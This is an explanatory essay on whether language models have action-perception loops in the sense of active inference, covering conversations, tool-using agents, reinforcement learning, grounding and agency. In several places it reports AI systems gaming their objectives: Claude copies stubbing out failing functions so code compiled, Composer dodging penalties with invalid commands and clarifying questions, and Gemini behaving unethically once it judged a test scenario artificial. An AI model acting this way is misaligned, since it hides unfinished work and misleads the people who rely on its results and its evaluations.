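"The pure predictive state is unstable," Kulveit told Filan. The April post similarly describes pure generative models as a "somewhat unstable subspace" of active inference systems. On this view, a simulator is the special case in which none of a model's output influences its input. Once some of it does, Kulveit expects the system to move away from pure prediction. Training would still fit the model to the world, but the process would also begin to change the world to match the model. The more information flows around this loop, he said, the more the result would look like an agent. He and his co-authors also expect tighter loops to make models more self-aware.

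Kulveit and Hadshar describe a dynamical system in which the model and the world's text keep altering each other, and in which retraining could favour computations that have already influenced the text. They say none of this requires the model to want anything. Nobody would need to give it a goal or try to make it more like an agent.

The post labels how sure its authors are of each part:

- They are "confident, borderline obvious" that the models have an actuator, in the sense that their output affects the world of text.
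- They are "moderately confident" about the next part, which covers both the claim that the loop is still open and the ways in which it may close.
- They mark as "speculative" what would follow from closing it, including the claim that models would increasingly pull the world in their direction.

Kulveit and colleagues dropped these labels from the November paper, where they write that active inference predicts that closing the loop "would naturally cause" models to become more agentic and to learn to change the world to match their predictions. The wording is firmer, but the paper adds no formal model or experiment to support it. The prediction rests on the theory's disputed claim that perception and action serve a single objective. An animal already has machinery that turns its prediction errors into movement, and Kulveit and colleagues would need to show that a language model would acquire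 something equivalent through repeated training.

"Unstable" could also mean only that developers are unlikely to leave models purely predictive. The commercial incentives support this weaker claim well, and it does not depend on active inference. It implies that models will act more and receive more feedback, but not that they will use the feedback to make the world match their predictions.

### What a pretrained model still lacks

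The abstract of *Predictive Minds* states that language models lack a tight feedback loop "but otherwise fit in the active inference paradigm". Kulveit conceded another difference in 2024, when Filan suggested that pretraining produces nothing like the fixed priors that lead an animal to keep itself warm and fed. Kulveit called this "basically correct" and said that a model that had only been pretrained would have beliefs and might implicitly move reality a bit closer to them, "but it really doesn't have some equivalent of the fixed priors". The 2023 post had already mentioned that the active inference literature assumes humans have fixed priors and that the simulator view leaves them out.

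The omission matters because an active inference agent's predictions and goals are different distributions. *Math for AI safety* represents the goals by a distribution, g, which gives a high probability to the observations the agent would like to receive. The agent scores each plan partly by its expected surprise measured against g. In the example of the animal in the sun, suppose g gives a probability of 0.99 to a normal temperature and 0.01 to overheating. If staying put would lead to overheating 80% of the time, that plan has an expected surprise of 3.69. If walking to the shade would reduce the chance to 5%, its expected surprise is 0.24. Even if the animal were quite certain that it would overheat by staying, it would still score that outcome badly, because g gives overheating a low probability.

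A pretrained language model makes predictions but has no g. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) similarly contrasts a language model, whose predictions depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language, with an organism, whose predictions depend on its history and also on the requirement that its future sensations be those of a creature in its normal state. A deployed model's frozen weights don't qualify as fixed priors, even though nothing a user writes can change them, because they were learned from the training text and further training on different text would revise them.

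Kulveit answered that post-training partially substitutes for fixed priors. Developers in effect fix the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say, and its predictions of particular words follow from those beliefs. Filan objected that people can undo the safety training of very large models for less than $100, which would be surprising if it had instilled anything fundamental. Kulveit agreed that the mechanism is shallower than in humans. A person's fixed priors are present from the start and everything the person learns develops around them, whereas developers build the predictor without fixed priors and then "try to somehow patch it".

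*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (July 2026), a more recent essay in the same tradition, gives post-training a larger role. It argues that post-training and system prompts are making models resemble control systems that enforce their priors through their actions. As an example of such a prior, it notes that the latest models are much less likely than older ones to give instructions for building lethal weapons.

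But the essay also contains evidence that the priors remain weak. In tests by Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro often described a scenario in its reasoning as artificial and then behaved unethically anyway. It might treat bad behaviour as expected if it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation, but avoided it if it took the scenario for a trap. The author concludes that the model predicts whatever would be most coherent in the situation and has no stable preference about the outcome. The results also fit the simpler explanation that a system has less reason to hold back once it has concluded that nobody is real. On either account, Gemini's behaviour depended on what it took the situation to be, whereas an animal's prior about its body temperature applies in every situation.

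## Loops that close within a conversation, a task or a training run

Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models lack fast feedback on the effects of their output and have only a slow loop from one model generation to the next. But each token a deployed model generates is added almost immediately to the text from which it predicts the next token. Two people suggested to Kulveit that this might already be an action-perception loop.

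### The context window as a shared space

Alec Tschantz, who has published research on active inference, raised the objection in a comment under Kulveit and Hadshar's post. He argued that the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, already provides the parts an action-perception loop needs. On his account, the model observes this text and adds to it, and its environment is whatever else writes there, such as a person typing replies.

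He imagined a model writing a history of human tool use while an outside process occasionally inserts a random token. The model reads the stray token and then steers the text back to tools. If the insertions follow a pattern, the text adapts to it. For example, if the tokens all relate to bronze, the model will describe Bronze Age tools.

The insertions are very surprising in the technical sense. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a token picked uniformly at random has an average surprise of at least ln 50,000, or about 10.8, whatever probabilities the model assigns. When the model draws a token from its own probabilities, the average surprise is only their entropy, which is about 0.69 if "stove" and "hob" each have probability one half. Surprise therefore falls as soon as the model resumes writing.

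Tschantz interprets this as the pursuit of a goal. Active inference usually expresses what an agent wants as a distribution over observations, and a language model has a distribution over sequences of text. In his terms, a model given "The cat sat on" wants to observe "the mat" and acts to make that happen. He therefore treats a model's predictions as also being its goals, whereas Kulveit accepts that a pretrained model has no equivalent of fixed priors.

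The bronze example counts against Tschantz. Enough tokens about bronze change what the model writes next, so evidence overrides the supposed goal. By contrast, an animal that predicts a body temperature of 37 °C does not revise that prediction to 40 °C, however long the sun heats it. There is also a simpler explanation for the model's return to the subject of tools, which is that writers digress and come back, and a model that has learned how texts continue will do the same.

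Tschantz himself raised the difficulty that an animal's actions usually change its environment, which then changes what the animal senses, while a language model writes directly into the text it reads. His counterexample is a model that asks the user a question, which prompts an answer from outside the model.

### Kulveit's answer to Filan

In 2024, Filan asked Kulveit why the loop isn't already closed, since a model "acts" by producing a token and then perceives that token. "I mean I think it sort of is," Kulveit replied, but he said that what happens while the model is running has no effect by default on how the model is updated. He compared this to having a short-term memory that is never stored. He expected a model to get better at acting, and at understanding what it is, over a long enough conversation. But he said pretraining is "way bigger" and gives the model most of its deep understanding.

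According to this answer, the loop exists but matters less than claimed. But active inference itself treats perception and learning as separate processes, so an animal that feels too hot and walks into the shade has completed an action-perception loop even if it learns nothing. A language model that asks a question and adapts to the answer has completed one in the same sense.

Sminchisescu (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, a position paper on machine perception. On this view, a system becomes an agent once it selects actions, including actions that determine what it will observe. A "deeper loop" arises when the outcomes of those actions also change its lasting memory, its representations or the way it predicts.

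### Agents that run commands and read the results

By 2026, developers were widely using language models as agents. The model writes a command, other software runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model bases its next output on that result.

Jarred Sumner (2026) describes a large example in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. In May 2026, he had Anthropic's Claude translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and translating the original 535,496 lines took 11 days. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

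The agents first went through every file, and none of the translated code worked. Sumner then had them work in loops. In one, a compiler, which checks source code and turns it into a runnable program, found about 16,000 errors. For each part of the program, one copy of Claude fixed the errors, two others looked for faults in the fixes, and another applied their corrections. Once the code compiled, further loops ran Bun's tests, saved the error messages and repaired whatever had failed. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

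Here the environment responded to the agents' own code with error messages that nobody had selected in advance. The agents could also carry out new experiments, which Clark says text-trained models cannot do. Suppose one of eight recent changes, all equally likely to be the cause, has broken a test. An agent can undo four of them and run the test again. If it passes, the fault is among those four, and otherwise it is among the rest. Each run provides one bit of information, so three runs are enough to find the faulty change.

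Some copies of Claude also removed errors without fixing the code. Sumner had asked for code that compiled, so they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which did compile. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Claude's weights stayed the same throughout. An agent's findings lasted only while they were in its context window, unless they were recorded in the code or in notes such as the translation guide that Sumner and Claude had prepared for the other copies. The lasting change was to the agents' surroundings. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June. Later agents therefore work inside software that earlier ones wrote.

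### How consequences reach the weights

Reinforcement learning makes the effects last, because the score for each attempt, or rollout, changes the weights. When the task is to repair a program, for example, the model issues commands and reads the results until it stops, and tests of the finished work determine the score. The new weights then go back to the servers that generate the next rollouts, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer's summary of a talk about Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools.

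Many of these algorithms compare several attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts pass the tests, the average score is 0.25. The successful attempts score 0.75 above the average, so the algorithm makes the tokens the model wrote in them more probable. The other six score 0.25 below it, and their tokens become less probable.

In active inference, an animal learns to predict what it will sense after it acts. During reinforcement learning, by contrast, developers usually compute the loss only on the tokens the model wrote, leaving out the compiler's messages. The model learns which commands tend to lead to a good score. It may also learn to predict their results, but only to the extent that this improves the score.

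A single score is also a poor guide to what went wrong in a long attempt. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a coding model whose rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, it receives the message "Tool not found" and carries on. One such mistake among hundreds of valid commands barely affects the final score. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, listing the available tools, and sees how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

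These tasks are simulations, but Cursor also trains on live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor releases a version of Composer, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks that the new version is no worse and releases it. In a comparison between versions, this training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by about 3%. For its autocomplete model, Cursor reports that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

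This comes close to continuous learning, the tightest loop that Kulveit and colleagues foresaw in 2023. But it happens in batches, and the signal is a reward instead of a prediction error.

Training on live use also taught Composer a habit its developers did not want. It received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. In Tschantz's example, a model can use a question to bring about a particular observation, but Composer's questions helped it avoid a penalty whatever the user answered. Jackson and colleagues changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits.

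### The share of training that has a loop

Kulveit's answer to Filan depends on how large pretraining is compared with the rest of training, and the proportions have changed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that post-training took 5,000 of the roughly 2.8 million GPU-hours used to train the model, or 0.2%. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one specialised processor. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the compute budget for reinforcement learning alone at more than 10% of the compute used for pretraining.

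*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a more detailed account of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Training the larger model's base took about 1.12 million GPU-hours, including some early post-training. Turning it into the finished reasoning model took another 97,000, about 8% of the total, mostly for reinforcement learning. Generating rollouts, in which the model acts, used 87% of the energy in this last stage, and comparatively little went into changing its weights.

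Some models depend more heavily on post-training. According to the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, so its progress for 18 months came from post-training. Digital Applied, a digital agency, reports secondhand that Cursor used more computing power to post-train Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining its base model. In the November talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compared the resources that frontier post-training now requires with those of pretraining in early 2023.

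Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may not keep growing. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) calculates how best to divide a compute budget between the training stages. In the best division, pretraining receives the largest share, and reinforcement learning's share rises and then falls as the total budget grows.

Computing power may also be a misleading measure of how much a model learns from each stage. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information about a rollout, and Olmo 3's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. In pretraining, each of those tokens would have had its own loss. Kulveit could therefore be right that most of a model's understanding comes from pretraining, even if developers used equal computing power for the two stages. But for models trained this way, the loop now feeds into the weights.

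The following table compares these loops with the slow one through training data.

| Loop | What acts | What comes back | What changes | Length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A deployed model, by writing | Its own words and the user's replies | The text in the context window | Seconds to minutes |
| Tool use | A deployed model, by issuing commands | Error messages, test results and files | The context window and the files or software | Seconds to hours |
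| Reinforcement learning on simulated tasks | A model in training | Tool results, and a score for the training algorithm | The model's weights | Typically minutes to hours |
| Reinforcement learning on live use | A released model | Users' reactions, which developers convert into rewards | The weights of the next version | About five hours for Composer |
| Training-data loop | A deployed model and the people who use its output | Text that developers collect | The weights of a later model | Months to years |

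### Whether a loop needs a marker of self-caused input

Animals use corollary discharge, an internal copy of a motor command, to recognise the effects of their own movements. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) tested whether simulated agents can manage without a record of their actions, by comparing agents that knew exactly what they had done with agents that had to infer it from their observations. The second design is closer to classical active inference, in which the brain predicts the sensations of a movement and reflexes carry the movement out, so the brain's model of the world contains no copy of the command.

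In one experiment, the agents had to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. They did not know at first what each action would do. Ten agents with a record and ten without one practised for 180 rounds. All ten with a record reached the goal in round 37, and all ten without one reached it in round 38. Both groups had lapses afterwards, and the worst were among those without a record. Overall, the two groups performed about equally well.

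The agents without a record needed far more computation. To interpret its observations, such an agent had to consider every sequence of actions it might have been following, up to 256 in the grid. An agent with a record only had to track the sequence it had carried out.

A loop can therefore work without a marker, at least in a world as simple as the grid. The agents always saw which square they were on, every action had a fixed effect, and nothing else could move them, so any change of position had to be the result of their own actions. In a conversation, other people write too, and there are far more possible actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model can write about 6 × 10^18 different four-token sequences, too many to consider one by one.

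Within a conversation, a language model's own words are in the context window, and chat systems mark which ones they are, so its position is similar to that of the agents with a record. But it may treat its own guesses as evidence, as in the example of the museum director whose name it picked at random. The result of a command can expose such a guess. For example, if a model invents a function and tries to run it, it will get an error message.

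Sumner reduced the problem by showing the copies of Claude that reviewed a change only the change, without the reasoning of the copy that had written it. The reviewers also had instructions to assume the change was wrong. One found code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

The training-data loop has no such record. Web pages do not reliably indicate whether a model wrote them, or which one, so a later model would have to infer what its predecessors had contributed. In a conversation with Filan, Kulveit described a comparable problem in which you see only the feeds from hundreds of security cameras in a large building and want to know which person on screen is you. The simplest way is to wave your hand. Filan replied that you could also look for the desk with all the monitors. During pretraining, a model is limited to something like Filan's method, because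 nothing it does will change the text it sees.

### What remains passive

When Pezzulo and colleagues call language models passive, they mean that people choose the model's data, that its outputs have no consequences for it and that it has no needs. All three still hold for pretraining on a fixed body of text, but not all of them hold in the faster loops.

In a conversation, a model can ask for information it lacks, and what it writes affects what it reads next. Tool use gives it more control over its data, because an agent can decide which file to open or which test to run. In both cases, the model's outputs affect what it does later in the conversation or task, but it learns nothing from these consequences if learning means a change to the weights.

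Reinforcement learning removes that limitation because the consequences of a model's actions help determine its weights. Developers still choose part of the data by selecting the tasks, but the model's own commands determine much of what it reads as it attempts them. Consequences can also affect weights through the training-data loop, though slowly and usually in a different model, and developers decide which text to include.

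None of these loops gives a model needs of its own. In *The Missing Reward*, Wen (2025) argues from an active inference perspective that AI systems that learn from their own experience still depend on people to design their rewards. In Wen's example, an AI laboratory assistant is told to complete an enzyme test efficiently. When the solution turns acidic, it might quickly add a concentrated base and splash corrosive liquid, because nobody included spills in the reward. Wen would replace rewards with built-in preferences like those used in active inference, but people would presumably have to specify those too.

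Composer's training illustrates how a reward differs from a need. Its developers could change what was bad for Composer by editing a rule, but nobody can make a lack of water harmless to an animal that way. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, and so avoided the penalty. They then began to count invalid commands as failures, and the trick stopped working.

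## Whether a closed loop would give a model meaning and agency

Pezzulo and colleagues argue that a model without an action-perception loop lacks meaning and agency. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a tighter loop would make a model more of an agent. Both arguments now apply to existing systems, because coding agents and models that learn from live use already have loops of some kind. Whether the arguments are sound depends partly on what "meaning" covers. It could cover a word referring to a thing, the thing mattering to whoever uses the word, or a system writing sensibly about the thing, and any one of these may occur without the others.

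### How a model's words could refer to things

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways on neighbouring islands. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. The octopus has never come across a coconut, so it is hard to believe that the word "coconut" in its messages is about coconuts.

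Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) resist that conclusion for language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask whether any of the vectors, or lists of numbers, that these models compute with represents something beyond patterns in language. They set aside other things that researchers call grounding, such as the link between the word "football" and memories of kicking a football. Such a link connects one representation to another but doesn't explain how either came to be about footballs.

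According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, most philosophers who work on the question agree on roughly what makes an internal state refer to something. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. Selection gives the state a function, which smoke lacks, and this makes it possible for the state to be wrong. For example, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

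Language models plausibly meet the requirement about information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who have. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in that chain. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly points out that words have a history of being used by people to refer to things.

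The requirement about selection is harder to meet, because pretraining selects internal states only for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true. The reward for an answer about the capital of Australia then depends partly on what the capital actually is. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where the best way to predict the next move is to keep track of the board. On this account, a model could refer to things without a closed loop, but the best-supported way for it to do so involves one, because the rewards depend on what the model writes.

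Raters can only reward what they believe to be true, so if most of them share a mistake, training will favour internal states that track the mistake. A compiler or test suite connects a model to the facts more directly, but only to facts about programs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine a brain implant that records everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its representation of "football" would be richly connected to sights and movements. But like a language model, the network would have learned only from other people's contact with the world. In SayCan, a real system, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot carries out. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language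 model, so they did not help connect its words to apples.

Newer robots are a better case. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that developers now train some models on images, body positions and movements together. Some internal states then survive training because they help the robot act successfully. They leave open which part of an agent with memory and tools would have representations, and whether the content of those representations would match any human concept.

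One reader of the post objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, and asked what the difference was. Coelho Mollo and Millière can partly accept the comparison because they claim so little. The cells that represent edges do not understand edges, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same may be true of a language model's internal states. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

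### What would make anything matter to a model

*The Problem of Meaning* uses "meaning" for relevance to the system itself. It draws on enactivism, a tradition in cognitive science that explains the mind through what an organism does to keep itself alive. A bacterium swims towards substances it can digest and away from harmful ones, changing course before the danger becomes fatal. Food matters to the bacterium because its internal processes depend on one another and would collapse without energy. On this view, even a reliable correlation between a system's states and its surroundings is only information.

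Both theories could be right about language models, because a model's word "uranium" might refer to uranium even if nothing matters to the model. Pezzulo and colleagues' argument about bodily needs concerns whether anything matters to a system, so it would be unaffected even if Coelho Mollo and Millière had solved the problem of reference. A model's lack of needs is also no reason to deny that its words refer.

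Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standard of success is its own. They answer no to both questions for language models, which learn by imitating human text and rely on external signals to judge their output. Coding agents complicate the first answer, since an agent that runs a test, sees it fail and repairs the code is assessing its own work, although people usually decide what counts as passing.

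A loop can therefore give a system feedback without giving it anything to lose. Kulveit and colleagues borrow Simon McGregor's distinction between having a tangible body and being physically situated. A language model in a data centre is physically situated, because it exchanges signals with people and machines through cables and screens. This answers the objection that the model exists nowhere in particular, but it does not show that the model has needs.

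Other researchers ask for more than McGregor's physical situation:

- *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that ChatGPT lacks physical sensors, as well as motors whose effects would change what it senses.
- *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) counts signals from inside the body as part of embodiment, along with interactions with the outside world.
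- Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that neither having a body nor moving it through space is enough. An embodied system in their sense continually renegotiates what its body is for, how it is built and whether it holds together.

A robot controlled by a language model could meet the requirement for sensors and motors but still not meet Beaulieu and Kriegman's requirement. If its arm broke, engineers would replace it, and nothing in the language model would depend on the repair.

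### Fluency without a point of view

Language models now use language competently. Many enactivists expected that no machine could do this without a living being's perspective. *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Tom Froese, describes the resulting dilemma: either language models have a meaningful perspective of their own despite lacking a biological body, or competence with language does not require such a perspective.

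Froese concludes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of "sense-maker". In 2023 he, Durt and Fuchs had taken the opposite view in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*. They attribute the models' fluency to patterns in how people use language, which they compare to a glove that speakers' hands have shaped and that now guides each hand that enters it. On this view, a language model has learned the shape of the glove from a great deal of text but has no hand. As an example, they asked GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, and it replied in the first person that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus.

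Froese now worries that if a system can be competent without having a perspective, it becomes harder to maintain that human thought is closely tied to lived experience. But human speech could depend on lived experience even if a machine can imitate its patterns without any. The view in the 2023 paper therefore seems less problematic than Froese suggests. If it is correct, though, the quality of a system's writing is poor evidence of whether it has a perspective. Experiments on specific abilities that supposedly depend on action are more informative.

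### What learners can pick up without acting

The best-known evidence for the importance of action comes from an experiment on kittens that the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported in 1963. They kept ten pairs of kittens in the dark for most of their early lives. For three hours a day, they put each pair in a cylinder with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness, and a mechanism moved the other along a matching path in a gondola. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

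The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop. Their partners did not, though they caught up after about two days of moving freely. The experiment is good evidence that animals need to move in order to coordinate sight with movement. It is weaker evidence about causal reasoning, and no evidence about learning from descriptions of what others have done.

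Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested causal reasoning directly. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to raise a chosen variable as high as possible. A neural network learned only to imitate the expert's moves.

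In the training examples, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself in episodes where D had the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, found the link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than four simpler strategies did, including two based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, where only five mattered in each episode, the network learned to experiment on the relevant five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

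The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next token. In a text-based game, it had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could still solve games in which the third property was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

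Explanations can even resolve ambiguities that observation alone cannot. In another experiment, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the scene which difference mattered. Agents that learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the odd shape when a different object was odd in each property.

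These results weaken Clark's comparison of a language model to someone who has a library of past experiments but cannot run a new one. A model can learn from the library how to experiment, and deployment can let it run new experiments. In the earlier example of the lamp and the radio, a model that has read how people trace faults can know to flip the switch at random moments. It still has to flip the switch, or have someone else do it, to find out about this particular lamp. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that their network had to intervene during the test and could not succeed by watching.

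Their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the training data contained an expert's experiments. They also expect learners that act during training to develop more robust strategies. The results therefore count against the claim that a model can reason about causes only if it acts while it learns, but not against the weaker claim that acting helps.

Researchers have also looked for knowledge of the world's structure inside language models. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, researchers gave GPT-3 small grids drawn in text characters, with a few examples matching words such as "left" to positions. GPT-3 could then apply related words to new grids, including rotated ones. Another study compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. A simple linear formula could translate between the two sets of internal representations, and the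 match improved as the models got larger. Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that a shared structure does not by itself establish that a model's words refer to things, because one can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things.

A model can also predict accurately with a poor grasp of causes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very well. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned shortcuts for predicting orbits that were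 of little use for other tasks.

In a similar example from Rafiee and Sutton, a system that has watched traffic lights can predict that red follows yellow without having learned how to make the lights change or what to do when they fail. The data may explain why these cases differ from Lampinen's. Orbits and working traffic lights follow the same rules throughout, and nobody in the recordings intervenes or explains anything. Human writing is full of interventions and explanations, so a model trained on it may learn more about causes.

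### Whether human data sets a ceiling

Pezzulo and colleagues suggested in 2025 that learning only from human-made data may cap what a system can discover. Mathematics has since provided a test. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026). The Xena Project (November 2026) found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

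A model first trained on human text has thus gone beyond what mathematicians knew. But Pezzulo and colleagues' suggestion concerned systems that learn only from human data. OpenAI's reasoning models are also trained extensively with reinforcement learning, and the unreleased model very probably was too. In the same paper, Pezzulo and colleagues anticipate that interactive training could lead to "superhuman" solutions, because human data would no longer set the limit. Read this way, the manuscripts support their view.

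However, they support only the paper's claims about interaction. A system can evidently make discoveries without hunger or a body to keep alive. In mathematics, the feedback can come from a program that checks a proof. The result depends on what the model wrote and can show that the model was wrong, so submitting a proof is a narrow kind of experiment.

Such a checker could raise the limit on what a model can achieve, even one never trained with reinforcement learning. Suppose each attempt by a pretrained model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a correct proof of some open problem, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of 3,000 attempts is correct is then 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%, and the checker will identify any correct proof. The model and checker together can therefore produce a proof that no person knew, even though the model learned only from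 people.

Mathematics also suits such a system unusually well, because new theorems follow from axioms that people have already written down. A model can't deduce from its training text whether a new drug is safe, so somebody eventually has to give the drug to patients. A stricter test of the ceiling would give OpenAI's 4,000 problems to a model that has only been pretrained, without a checker to sort its answers.

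### Beliefs, preferences and control

Wilson, Albarracin and five colleagues, including Friston, propose a definition of agency that does not require a living body (2026, in *Active Inference*). Under this definition, an agent acts on its own beliefs and preferences, its actions follow rationally from its model of the world, and an observer can explain the actions by tracing them to those internal states. For example, someone who turns on the light to reach the fridge is an agent in this sense because she wants to eat and believes the fridge is in the kitchen.

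Like the animal in the sun, the authors' simulated agents have preferences separate from their beliefs. They choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which depends on both what they would like to observe and what they would learn.

To measure how much agency a system has, they use empowerment, the amount of control its actions give it over what it will observe:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

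*A* is the action, *O* is the next observation, and *I* is their mutual information, the number of bits that the action reveals about the observation. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions, p(a), so empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent wants to do. If all actions lead to the same observation, empowerment is zero. If *n* actions lead to *n* different observations, it is log₂ *n* bits.

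Wilson and colleagues calculate it for a simulated animal in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, but the animal does not know which is which. It can enter the left arm, enter the right arm or visit a cue that points to the cheese. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave, so it keeps getting the cheese or the shock.

| Situation | Results the animal can choose between | Empowerment |
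|---|---|---|
| At the start | Seeing the cue, or an arm with unknown contents | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Inside an arm | None, since every action has the same result | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| After seeing the cue | Cheese, a shock or the cue | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits |

The left and right arms count as a single option at the start because the animal expects the same even chance of cheese or shock in each. They become separate options once the animal sees the cue. The authors conclude that exploration increases an agent's control, and that an agent needs some control to explore.

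They calculate empowerment from what the animal could do. They acknowledge that if one counts only the actions it would actually choose, an animal that loves cheese has zero empowerment throughout, because it will always visit the cue and then the cheese. Empowerment as they calculate it is therefore closer to a measure of opportunity than of agency, and the requirement for beliefs and preferences has to account for what it leaves out.

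### Applying the criteria to language models

Wilson and colleagues test their measure only in the maze, but one can estimate roughly how language models would compare.

| System | Beliefs | Preferences | Can an observer trace actions to them? | Control over later observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model during pretraining | Arguably, in its representations | None | There are no actions to trace | None |
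| Tool-using agent | Arguably, and tool results can update them | Partial, from post-training | Only in part | Often considerable |
| Succession of models | Spread over separate models | None that clearly belongs to the succession | Hardly | Indirect and slow |

During pretraining, a model's predictions don't affect the next token of the text, so its empowerment is zero. When the model generates text, it reads back what it writes, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it has log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, of control over the next token it reads. That is nearly ten times the animal's best score, but a program that picked tokens at random and read them back would score just as high.

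The authors encountered a form of this problem in the maze. In a standard software version, the animal also observes its own position, so every action already leads to a different observation and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. They suggest counting only the observations about which the agent has preferences. A pretrained model has no preferences in this sense, so its control over its own text would not count toward its empowerment.

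A tool-using agent can control more than its own words. Suppose again that one of eight recent changes has broken a test, and that an agent trying to make the test pass may undo only one of them. At first, every choice has the same one-in-eight chance of success, so given what it knows, the agent has no control over the result. After it reads an error message that identifies the faulty change, it can decide whether the test will pass, and its empowerment rises to one bit. The error message plays the same role as the cue in the maze.

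The agent does less well on the other criteria. Post-training gives it something like preferences, but Gemini's behaviour in Google DeepMind's tests depended on whether it thought the situation was real. An observer can read an agent's written reasoning, but that text may not reflect the computation that produced the action. Wilson and colleagues contrast their agents, whose beliefs and preferences are explicit probabilities, with neural networks that map input directly to action.

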